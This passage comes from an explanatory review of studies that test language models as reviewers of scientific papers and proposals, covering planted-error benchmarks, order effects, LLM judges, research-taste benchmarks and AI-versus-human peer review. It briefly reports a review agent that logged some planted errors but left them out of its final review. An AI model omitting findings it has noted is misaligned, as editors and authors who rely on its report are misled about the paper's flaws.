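A model can also give a flawed paper a high score. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 165 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clear acceptances 6.8. The models gave every group of papers an average between 7.0 and 8.1. Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers and left in the evidence that contradicted the errors. The models found 12.1% of them when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers and figures.

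When the models were shown the figures, they gave higher scores and detected errors less often. Half of the reviews written without figures described figures anyway. Alharbi also had one of the models decide, as editor, whether to accept each paper. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6. That rule would accept almost everything, since the models' average scores were above 6 even for clear rejections.

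Author affiliations made no meaningful difference to either model. Qwen's average score was 7.43 with no names, 7.44 with prestigious universities and 7.38 with obscure ones. The obscure universities were invented, so the test does not show how the models would treat a real institution with a poor reputation. A fair process also does not guarantee a good review, since both models treated all authors alike but missed most of the errors.

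#### Missing information and pooled reviews

Missing information is harder to notice in a paper than a contradiction. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. For one of these, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader cannot rule out that they tried many analyses and published the best.

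Pooling also raised the detection rate in other fields. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Their best system found 71.6% of the errors, and six models together found 83.3%. But pooling also leaves more comments for someone to read. The eleven runs that Litvak lists produced 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Litvak did not measure how many were correct.

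### Choosing the sounder of two proposals

An assistant that proposes experiments has to judge them before anyone runs them. For Tampered ML, Ebadian and colleagues reconstructed proposals from 981 papers that leading machine-learning conferences had selected for talks or as highlights. They then planted one flaw in a copy of each proposal, which gave 1,858 pairs. A typical proposal has about 1,050 words, and the typical edit changes 2% of the text. The model gets the research question and both versions, and picks the more methodologically sound one. It must work out how a small change affects the experiment, but it doesn't have to search a long paper.

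A fifth of the flaws are confounded comparisons, in which something other than the treatment differs between the groups. In the migraine trial, the drug group might also get advice about sleep. In an unfair comparison, one method gets an advantage, such as more tuning. In a measurement mismatch, the metric does not fit the claim, as when a trial of migraine prevention records only how long each attack lasts. A blocked mechanism means that the method is tested where it could not help, as when a preventive drug is tested on people who never have migraines. Other categories include circular evaluation, broken theoretical assumptions and data leakage, where a method uses information it should not have.

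#### Order effects

Each model sees every pair twice, once with the original first and once with it second. Let N be the number of pairs, F the number the model gets right when the original comes first, S the number it gets right when the original comes second, and B the number it gets right both times. The two scores are:

per-order accuracy = (F + S) / 2N

both-orders accuracy = B / N

Random guessing would score 50% when each order is scored separately and 25% when a model must be right in both orders. The difference between the two scores is half the share of pairs that a model gets right in only one order. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 66% per order but only 43% in both orders, so for about 46% of the pairs its choice depended on which proposal it read first. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% in both orders.

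When models chose correctly in only one of the two orders, it was usually the one with the original first. They were seldom just guessing. An LLM judge compared their reasoning with the description of the planted flaw and found that Opus 4.6 had correctly explained the flaw in 92% of these cases, even though it chose the flawed design in the other order. In one example from the paper, a model wrote that leaving failed runs out of the results "raises a red flag", but praised the exclusion when it saw the same two designs in the other order.

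The models' explanations for their wrong choices suggest that they often noticed the relevant issue but gave it too little weight. Some treated detail as rigour. One preferred a design that leaked information because the leak was "explicitly disclosed". Others preferred common practice in the field, or repeated the flawed proposal's own justification. An assistant that judges this way will favour proposals that look careful. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) found a related problem in a small review agent that keeps a log of its findings. The agent reported only 27% of the logical errors planted in 115 papers, and it had logged some of the others but left them out of the review.

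On 896 of the harder pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when Ebadian and colleagues told them that one design contained a planted flaw, and better still when also told the type of flaw. Nobody can give such a hint about a real proposal, and there is usually no sound version to compare it with. When models rated each proposal alone from 0 to 100, Opus 5 rated the original higher in 68.8% of 1,000 pairs, where chance is 50%. Every model's accuracy was 4 to 19 percentage points lower than in the direct comparison.

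#### How the choice of pairs affects the score

Before finalizing the set, Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a group of models had solved in both orders. This lowers the scores, though they don't report by how much. If, for example, they had removed 1,000 pairs that Opus 5 would have solved, its score on the full set would have been (1,447 + 1,000) / 2,858, or 86%, instead of 77.9%. The 77.9% score is therefore useful for comparing models, but it does not estimate how many flaws Opus 5 would catch in ordinary proposals.

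The filter also probably left a higher share of doubtful pairs, because the flaws that models miss are less often real. Human validators reviewed 210 pairs and judged a pair valid if its flaw was real and consequential. They judged 66% valid among the pairs that three strong models all failed, and 93% among those that all three solved. Weighting each group by its share of the benchmark gives the overall estimate of 86%. Validators most often rejected a pair because they thought the edited design was a legitimate alternative. A perfect judge of experiments would sometimes disagree with the answer key on such pairs and so score below 100%.

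These validators preferred the original design in 59% of pairs before they learned which one it was. This figure is not comparable with the models' scores, because the validators could also answer "unclear" and the sample contained unusually many difficult pairs.

### False alarms when errors are rare

İlter's audit of references showed that most of a checker's alarms can be false when errors are rare. Planted errors are usually much more frequent than real ones, so a test can hide this problem. Suppose a paper contains 500 checkable statements, and one of them is wrong. A checker catches 80% of wrong statements and flags 2% of correct ones. On average it raises 0.8 true alarms and about 10 false ones (499 × 0.02), so only about 7% of its alarms are true.

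Suppose a tester plants errors in the same paper until ten statements are wrong. The same checker raises 8 true alarms and still about 10 false ones, so 45% of its alarms are true. The checker is no better than before, but its alarms look six times as reliable. In general, if a share p of the statements is wrong, and the checker flags a share d of the wrong statements and a share f of the correct ones, then the share of its alarms that are true is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

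The 2% in this example is a share of correct statements, whereas Zubeldia's false-positive rate is a share of the comments a system makes on clean copies. If those papers had been flawless, every comment would have been a false positive and the rate would have been 100%. Skepthical's rates of 2.8% and 4.0% amount to about three false comments out of 106 and four out of 99. The graders thought the others were correct or at least arguable, so the "clean" preprints evidently had plenty of small problems.

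The share of a system's comments that are false can rise even when it makes fewer false comments. With the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 made 131 comments on the clean machine-learning papers, of which 12 were false. With the full instructions it made 69 comments, of which 9 were false, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%. Mathematical comments were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, graders judged 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

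A true comment may still not be worth reading. When Nguyen and colleagues put a review tool online, its comments got 1.44 likes for every dislike, and most complaints were about false positives and nitpicking. One remedy is to have the model rank the possible errors it finds so that the reader can check only the first few. *FLAWS* (2025) scores models on such ranked lists, and how the models compare depends on the length of the list. Grok 4 and GPT-5 led when only the first suggestion counted, but DeepSeek's model scored higher than Grok 4 on longer lists.

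### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, because whoever writes them has to make each one definite and checkable. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested the same review systems on both kinds in *Beyond Imitation*. They planted 1,164 contradictions in papers from AI conferences, and their own system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, found more than 70% of those that affected a paper's main claims. In papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error, it found 16% of the errors under strict grading and 26% when a review only had to raise a similar problem.

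Other differences between the two sets could explain part of this gap. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, while the review systems were designed for machine learning. Some authors were also vague about what had gone wrong. One note mentioned only "a flaw in Lemma 9". The system had questioned whether Lemma 9 was correct, but the strict grader did not count this as a match. Finally, human raters said that 34% of a sample of 50 planted contradictions did not fit the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written.

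The best-known test with real errors is SPOT. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 91 errors in 83 papers from withdrawal notices and from PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published work. They kept only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, found 21.1% of them. Its precision, the share of its reported errors that matched one on the list, was 6.1%. Son and colleagues counted every other report as false because they thought a model was very unlikely to find a real error missing from the list. Zubeldia's results suggest that this assumption would be too harsh on newer models.

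Newer models also find more of the listed errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT. The paper lists this next to o3's 21.1%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because o3's covers all 91 errors, including 27 duplicated images, none of which o3 found even in four attempts. On equations and proofs alone, o3 found 62.6% given four attempts. Google's researchers also used a new grader that accepts mathematically equivalent descriptions of an error. Some of the improvement is surely real, but with only 29 errors, the 95% confidence interval around 55% is roughly 37% to 73%.

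Sets of real errors also have a selection problem. SPOT contains only mistakes that somebody noticed, the authors admitted and a reader can see in the paper. Of its 91 errors, only two concern the set-up of an experiment and four concern the reporting of statistics. A poorly designed trial seldom leads to a retraction, so SPOT contains almost none of the flaws that require the most scientific judgement. A tester can plant as many of these as needed. Nobody knows how common each kind of error is in ordinary papers, so, as Litvak points out, a model that finds 70% of the errors in a set with equal numbers of each kind could do much better or worse on the errors that scientists actually make.

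### Language models as graders

Most of these detection rates depend on an LLM judge deciding whether a review has identified the planted error. This is a fairly easy task, since the judge has a description of the error to look for. One of Zubeldia's team graded the reviews of one paper without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel counted a detection that the person rejected, so the detection rate for that paper was 34.8% by the panel's grading and 31.1% by the person's. Alharbi's judge agreed with a human on 92.1% of 63 decisions.

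Other judges tend to be too strict. Teo and colleagues used o3, which almost never credited a review with finding an error that was not there, but recognised only 86.8% of the cases in which their system had found the contradiction. If that rate held throughout, a measured detection rate of 70% would correspond to a true rate of about 81%. An error of this size could reverse the ranking of two systems with similar scores, but it could not explain the 50-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

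A judge might also favour reviews by models from its own company. Zubeldia and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts with those of the other two on the same reviews. On average, judges credited their own company's models with slightly fewer detections than the other judges did, by 1.4 percentage points in astrophysics and 0.2 in machine learning. This rules out any large favouritism towards a judge's own company, but all three judges could still share a preference for some style of writing. In Tampered ML, Opus 4.6 had no obvious advantage from having written the flaws, and picked the sound design in both orders only 43% of the time.

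Judges are much less reliable when they have no answer key. To measure false positives, they have to decide whether a criticism of an unedited paper is right, which requires the same judgement the test is supposed to measure. The correlation between the verdicts of any two of Zubeldia's judges was at least 0.90 for planted errors, but between 0.32 and 0.58 for general criticisms of unedited papers. The team checked the mathematical criticisms with Skepthical's own mathematics module, so a mistake in that module could both produce a false comment and cause it to be approved. They did not compare any false-positive verdicts with a human's.

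## Comparing AI preferences with those of experts and research communities

A proposal can be free of errors and still not be worth funding. Suppose three teams want to follow up the small migraine trial, one with more patients, one with a lower dose and one with teenagers. If all three designs are sound, the proposals alone don't show which team should get the grant. Many tests of research taste therefore use people's preferences as the ground truth. The tester can ask specialists which trial they would fund, see which trials other researchers went on to run, or look at which papers got into the best journals and collected the most citations. An assistant then scores well by agreeing with people, so its score is only as good a measure of research taste as their preferences are.

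### What experienced researchers prefer

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models share the preferences of AI safety researchers. Much of this field concerns AI systems that do not exist yet, so proposals often cannot be checked against results. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme and infer questions that might have led to them. The model then wrote three new proposals of about 280 words each for 45 questions, making 135 in total.

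Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated each question's proposals and stated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussing the proposals in pairs, researchers agreed on which of two was better only 53% of the time, close to chance. Afterwards, judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence matched those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair 68% of the time. Across all levels of confidence, however, agreement after discussion was 49%, slightly lower than before. Averaging two partners' original scores did not raise agreement either. Discussion may have mainly helped researchers recognise which of their own opinions they could defend.

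The recordings show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of 129 disagreements, the main cause was that one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix both problems. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Careful people can go on disagreeing about what to expect and how to weigh these criteria.

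For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. They treated the researcher's preference in each pair as the correct answer. To estimate how well another expert would do, they took a score for each proposal from someone in the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. These scores agreed with the correct answer on 77% of the 85 pairs that were not ties.

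That estimate is rough, ranging from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs Baig and colleagues dropped to enforce the limit of ten. When they used only researchers who had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but this covered just 50 pairs. The team also chose its filters partly because they raised agreement in the same data, which may make the figure too high. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 answers, so the benchmark largely measures agreement with two people.

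Anthropic's Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, agreeing with the answers on 48% of pairs at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. The other models scored between 41% and 59% at their highest settings, and none was clearly above chance. Each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. Its improvement with effort is a little more convincing, because it improved similarly when rating each proposal alone (46% to 58%).

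| Pairs | Fable 5 at highest effort | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| All 92 | 60% | 77% |
| 74 pairs written for different questions | 69% with the questions shown, 61% without | 76% |
| 18 pairs written for the same question | 31% with the question shown, 47% without | 82% |
| 52 pairs without the four most frequent proposals | 62% | about 70% |

The 31% arose because the models often favoured the idea that answered the question more closely. Both they and the researchers had been instructed to ignore this and judge each idea on its merits. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by 17 points on average. Part of the gap between models and people therefore comes from models judging the wrong thing, which may be easier to correct than poor taste.

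A more basic objection is that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, a total of ten minutes per proposal, and some topics were outside their specialities. The models had the same short texts, and the leading ones typically wrote at most a few thousand tokens (word fragments) before answering. The models also answered alone, whereas the researchers whose preferences became the answers had talked to a colleague first. TASTE is therefore good evidence that models predict researchers' quick opinions poorly, but much weaker evidence about which projects either would choose after a week of reading.

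### How disagreement limits the score

Suppose 70% of migraine specialists would fund the larger trial and 30% would fund the lower-dose trial. A tester asks one specialist at random and treats the reply as correct. On questions like this, an assistant that chooses the larger trial will match the reply 70% of the time, and it cannot do better without knowing which specialist the tester asked. A second specialist chosen at random would agree with the first only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An assistant can therefore score higher than the average expert on this task by choosing the majority's answer.

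In general, let m be the share of experts who hold the majority view on a question. Averaged over all the questions:

highest possible score = average of m

agreement between two experts = average of m² + (1 − m)²

Testers usually know the agreement but not m. If agreement is 77% and experts split in the same proportion on every question, then m is 0.87 and the highest possible score is 87%. But agreement would also be 77% if the experts were unanimous on 54% of the questions and evenly divided on the rest. The highest possible score would then be 77%, since nobody can do better than chance on the evenly divided questions. Any other pattern of disagreement gives a highest possible score between 77% and 87%.

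| Agreement between two experts | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 53% | 53–62% |
| 68% | 68–80% |
| 77% | 77–87% |
| 83% | 83–91% |

Even a perfect predictor of TASTE's researchers might therefore have scored below 62% without the discussion and the filters. The limit for the finished benchmark could be higher than 87%, because the calculation assumes that all experts are equally reliable, whereas TASTE's answers come from confident researchers and were checked by people regardless of their confidence.

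These limits apply to an assistant that predicts experts' choices. An assistant that always identified the better proposal could score lower, because it would disagree with most experts whenever they were wrong. If experts split 87 to 13 on every question and the majority was wrong on a tenth of them, this assistant would score about 80%, while one that copied the majority would score 87%.

Disagreement among researchers does not explain why the models did so badly on TASTE. Fable 5 scored only 64% on the 63 pairs where the other researchers backed the answer, and 56% on the 16 pairs where they opposed it. Kimi K3, the runner-up, scored 57% and 56% respectively.

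Noisy ratings can also make proposals of unequal quality look equal. In a side experiment, Baig and colleagues asked researchers to compare model-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, without a discussion or confidence ratings. Each kind won about half the time, but this is weak evidence that the models had caught up with people. The researchers agreed with one another only about half the time, so the result would probably have been close to 50% whichever kind was better.

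### What a research community goes on to do

Researchers also reveal their preferences through the work they do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals written by AI agents with 11,566 papers that appeared between January and August 2026. The proposals and papers cover four areas of computer science: machine-learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions. The agents used six language models and were given the literature in these areas up to the end of 2025.

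One comparison covers what the agents chose to read, measured by the overlap between the works cited in their proposals and those cited in papers. If a proposal and a paper each cite 20 works and have 8 in common, they cite 32 different works between them, so their overlap is 8/32, or 25%. The score combines each proposal's overlap with its closest paper and each paper's overlap with its closest proposal. A thousand proposals on one popular topic would score badly, because most papers would have no close match.

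To make ideas comparable, a language model summarises every abstract under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each heading, another model then checks whether any of the five proposals most similar to a paper matches it. Rare matches get more weight, so a match between research plans counts for more than the fact that the paper and the proposal both offer a new method.

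Zhong and colleagues also scored the 2026 papers against one another and called the result the human level. The agents reached about 26% of it on citations and 18% on ideas. The 18% is a ratio of two low scores, not the share of the community's ideas that the agents anticipated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the human papers scored about 12 on idea matching and the agents about 2. Researchers seldom duplicate one another's ideas either. The human papers could also draw on work published during the year, which the agents could not read, so the human level is a reference point rather than a fair comparison.

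Writing more proposals did not close the gap. When the team had the models write as many proposals as there were human papers, up to 17 times as many as before, scores rose slowly and then levelled off. The results also show no sign that models remembered the 2026 papers from training. The two models trained before 2026 reached 26% of the human level on ideas, while the four newer ones reached only 14%.

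The agents found the problems the research community worked on more often than they found its solutions. For example, one 2026 paper addressed the delay that occurs when large models fetch some of their parts from slow storage. Its solution was to retrain the component that selects the parts so that it would reuse recent ones. An AI proposal addressed the same delay by predicting which parts the model would need and fetching them early. The benchmark correctly counts this as a different approach, but that does not make it a worse one.

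#### Whether the unmatched ideas are any good

A proposal that matches no paper might be a good idea that everyone overlooked. To test this, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven experienced reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. Half of the documents in each group had a match in the other. Each document got two reviews, and the table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

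| Documents | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that match a paper | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Proposals with no match | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| Papers that match a proposal | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Papers with no match | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. This is plausible on average, but the evidence is thin. The two groups differ by only 1.3 points in overall rating. The 7.6-point difference in expected success is larger, but with 48 proposals in each group, some of it could be due to chance. A group with a weak average could also contain a few excellent ideas, which are what a research programme would want to find.

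The larger gap between proposals and papers has other possible explanations. Reviewers saw the abstracts, and the abstract of a finished paper often reports that the method worked, which makes it easy to expect success. The blinding was also imperfect. Reviewers labelled the proposals as AI-generated in 86% of their reviews, compared with 39% for the papers, and may have given them lower scores for that reason.

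### Learning from journals and citations

A model needs thousands of examples to learn experts' preferences, and collecting them by asking experts is slow. Journals and citations provide such examples with little effort. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published a paper. They gave the models only a short pitch with the paper's research question and theoretical framing, leaving out the methods, results, authors and journal.

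After training on a few thousand examples per field, the best model in each field scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology), compared with 25% for guessing. In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members judged the same 120 pitches as the models. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, scored 59.2% after training. The experts' majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches that had a clear winner, and eleven leading models without this training averaged 31.1%. The trained models' confidence scores were also useful. Across the eight fields, the models were right 94.6% of the time on the tenth of pitches they were most confident about.

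These results do not show that a small model judges management research better than its editors do. The experts hardly agreed on the tiers, scoring 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed better on the rough order of the pitches, which suggests that they drew the boundaries between tiers in different places. The models were trained on 4,479 examples of where those boundaries lay. GPT-4.1 gained much less from training when it only had to pick the better-published of two pitches, scoring 76.0% before and 84.3% after. Editors also normally see a study's methods and results, which the pitches left out.

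Citations provide even more examples. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited significantly more than the other. They trained a model to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. The best version chose correctly, whichever paper was shown first, on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. It did so on 83.1% of pairs from 2025, after the training period. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the 1,000 test pairs without special training, so the trained model's lead is too small to mean much.

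The team then used this judge to train a second model to propose follow-up ideas to a paper. The second model writes several ideas, the judge compares every pair, and ideas that win more comparisons earn a higher reward. Tong and colleagues report that the trained model's ideas have higher potential impact than the untrained model's. But other language models rated the ideas, which nobody has cited, so the finding depends on models' predictions of what will be popular.

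Gong and colleagues object to citations as a training signal because they build up over years and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. The journal tiers they use instead also reflect prestige to some extent. Gong and colleagues assigned the tiers themselves in management, and in the other fields they relied on nominations from experts, who considered the journals' standing and how much publishing in them counts toward tenure. They therefore call the tiers a proxy for quality.

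Other benchmarks build popularity into the answer even more directly. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), by Gao, Li and colleagues, gives 300 papers in six disciplines a "taste" score from 0 to 100. Citations make up 29.5% of the score, the journal's standing 15.3%, and the size and international spread of the team 10.1%. One physics paper from 1998 has a total of 46.4 and a team score of 13.8. A team score of 100 would raise its total by 8.7 points without any change to the science. Models generally did better on this benchmark when they could query databases of citations and authors, as one would expect, since much of the answer comes from those databases. TastyBench, a 2025 benchmark that Baig and colleagues cite as earlier work, uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper collects citations. This shortens the wait for an answer but probably gives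 more weight to fashionable work.

### Good judgement or shared fashion?

There are good reasons to treat an AI's agreement with experts as a sign of judgement. Tong and colleagues draw on the philosopher David Hume, who held that the joint verdict of qualified judges can establish a standard of taste. Each judge has quirks and makes mistakes, but these partly cancel out when many people judge independently. Scientists also have reasons to care about being right, since a researcher who builds on a bad idea may waste years. Even without a theory of taste, a model that could predict what a good supervisor would say about a proposal would be useful when the supervisor was busy.

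Averaging many experts' judgements cancels out their mistakes only when those mistakes are independent. If most migraine specialists favour a new class of drug because everyone is talking about it, asking a hundred of them will not remove the bias. Papers on the drug will get into better journals and collect more citations, and a model trained on journal placement or citations will learn the same preference. Testing the model on other measures of attention would not expose the problem. Tong and colleagues found that their judge's skill carried over to unseen fields and to other community metrics, but a paper can do well on those metrics for the same reasons it gets cited.

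Prestige and fashion affect some standards more than others. Prestige can hardly affect TASTE, because one model wrote all the proposals and they carry no authors or journals. Fashion can affect it, since all ten researchers came from two connected communities in AI safety. However, researchers changed their minds in discussion for good reasons, such as having misread a proposal, which suggests that their preferences weren't only fashion. Both prestige and fashion can affect journal tiers and citations, and a model can predict a study's journal tier or citations without assessing whether the study could answer its question.

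Testing a model on papers published years after its training data can help separate judgement from passing fashion. Gong and colleagues trained a model on management papers from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles published after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent papers. The version trained on older papers had fewer examples but kept about two thirds of the advantage over guessing, so most of what it learned was not a short-lived trend. It could still be a lasting preference for certain topics or styles of theory. The team attributes the lower score to journals raising their standards, though a change in popular topics would have a similar effect.

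*IdeaTaste* offers a more direct test, because it measures agreement and quality separately. Zhong and colleagues state that a close match to the community does not by itself imply better research. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and got the highest rating, 46.9, close to the 49.5 given to the human papers. These ratings are rough, with 16 proposals per model, and may reflect the reviewers' own fashions. Even so, they count against treating agreement with the community as a reliable sign of good taste.

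## AI reviews beside human reviews

Peer review is the usual way to judge finished research. An editor or conference committee sends the paper to a few researchers in the same field, who criticise it and advise on whether to publish it. These reviewers see the methods and results as well as the idea, so they have more information than the people who rated short proposals for TASTE. An obvious way to test an AI reviewer is to compare its reviews with human reviews, but how much a match means depends on how consistent the human reviewers are.

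### How often human reviewers agree

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice measured how consistent its review decisions are. In 2014 its organisers gave about a tenth of the submissions to two committees working independently, which reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of those papers. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, and *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) cites the result that as many as 23% of decisions may depend purely on which reviewers a paper gets.

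A 23% disagreement rate is substantial because the conference accepted only about 25% of its papers. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 23, then on average both accept the same 13.5 papers, and each accepts another 11.5 that the other rejects. A paper that one committee accepts therefore has a 46% chance of rejection by the other. Committees that each picked 25 papers at random would disagree on an average of 37.5 of the 100, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

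These numbers also make raw agreement a poor measure of an AI reviewer. A second committee would match the first on 77% of papers, but so would a program that rejected everything on 75%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two committees, chance agreement is 62.5%, so kappa is (0.77 − 0.625) / 0.375, or about 0.39. The program that rejects everything gets 0. Grant panels may be less consistent than these committees. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites a study of 65 medical grant proposals in which two panels agreed with a kappa of 0.23, whether the reviewers discussed the proposals or just averaged their scores.

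An AI that predicted committee decisions as well as possible would score between 77% and 87%, by the same calculation as for TASTE. A single acceptance is also weak evidence that a paper is good, including when an AI wrote the paper and the reviewers did not know. Some recent human reviews were also written with help from AI. The ICLR paper cites one estimate that this was true of at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024, another large machine-learning conference.

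An AI review could disagree with a human one and still be better, because readers like it more, it is more accurate, or it does more to improve the paper or the editor's decision. Suppose an AI reviews the report of the large migraine trial. The authors may like its four polite pages on clearer figures and further analyses, even if it wrongly says the trial had no placebo group. A review that is both pleasant and correct may still change neither the paper nor the editor's decision, because it misses the fact that the doctors knew who was taking the drug. Most comparisons of AI and human reviews measure which one readers like, fewer check which is correct, and very few measure the effect on the paper or the decision.

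### Which reviews readers prefer

The largest test took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference whose organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the system, which ran on GPT-5, finished in less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. It examined each paper in five stages:

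- **Story:** the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports the main claim.
- **Presentation:** clarity and organisation.
- **Evaluations:** comparisons, data and statistics, with Python code for checking them.
- **Correctness:** equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables, also with Python.
- **Significance:** how the paper compares with published work found through a web search.

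The system then drafted a review, checked it against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. The reviews gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace human reviewers.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 voluntary questionnaires, each about one review, in which they rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61), and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54) and the research design (0.49). But respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), make technical errors of their own (0.22) and give wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

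The respondents chose to take part and knew which review came from the AI, so enthusiasm or hostility towards AI could have affected their answers. Authors also had a reason to resent the human reviews, because only those included scores that could lead to rejection, and they did prefer AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. The overall averages mix the two groups unevenly, since authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated every review 0.3 points lower than committee members did, this imbalance alone would give the AI a lead of 0.11. That is too small to explain the AI's largest leads, but it is as large as the smallest difference in the survey.

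#### Paid experts against a newer model

Conference reviewers are busy and unpaid, so a fairer test of human reviewing would use better reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used reviews from rapidPeer, a service run by the Harvard institute that King directs. The service pays outside experts to read a full manuscript before the author submits it to a journal, and to write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. The study covers all 124 eligible manuscripts from 2019 to 2026, with 134 human reviews.

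Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice. In the "matched" condition, it had the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it had a custom prompt and could search the web. Even in the matched condition, the model and the human reviewers had slightly different material, because the humans could consult supplementary files and the model's training data may have included work published after the submission.

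*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) compares pairs of reviews, one written by an AI and one by a human. GPT-5.5, made by a different company than the AI reviewer, judged each pair overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it regardless of which review was shown first. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs without knowing that an AI had written one review in each. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review overall every time, and the editors did so in 26 of their 30 judgements. The AI review won 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the judge and the area.

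Language models may prefer the way language models write. To test this, King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and the AI reviews kept their lead. They also kept it among reviews of similar length. GPT-5.5 first judged the reviews without the manuscript, so it might have favored confident criticism that did not fit the paper. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when it had the full manuscript. These checks make it unlikely that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI reviews only for their style. However, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 may still value the same kinds of criticism and overlook the same problems. The editors' verdicts are therefore important, but they cover only ten manuscripts.

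Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, accepts that language models review papers well but relays several objections. The manuscripts were almost all quantitative, a language model drew up the dimensions of comparison, and the editors may not have been experts in the manuscripts' subjects. The choice of dimensions matters little for the overall preference, which did not depend on adding them up. The editors' expertise matters more, because an editor from another field can tell that a review is clear and thorough but may not notice that it missed an assumption every specialist would question.

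#### Why two journal comparisons conflict

Two earlier comparisons used reviews from medical journals and reached opposite results. According to King and Worthington's summary of one study, human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. *Just Ask the Model* adds that the AI reviews focused less on interpretation and originality. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context.

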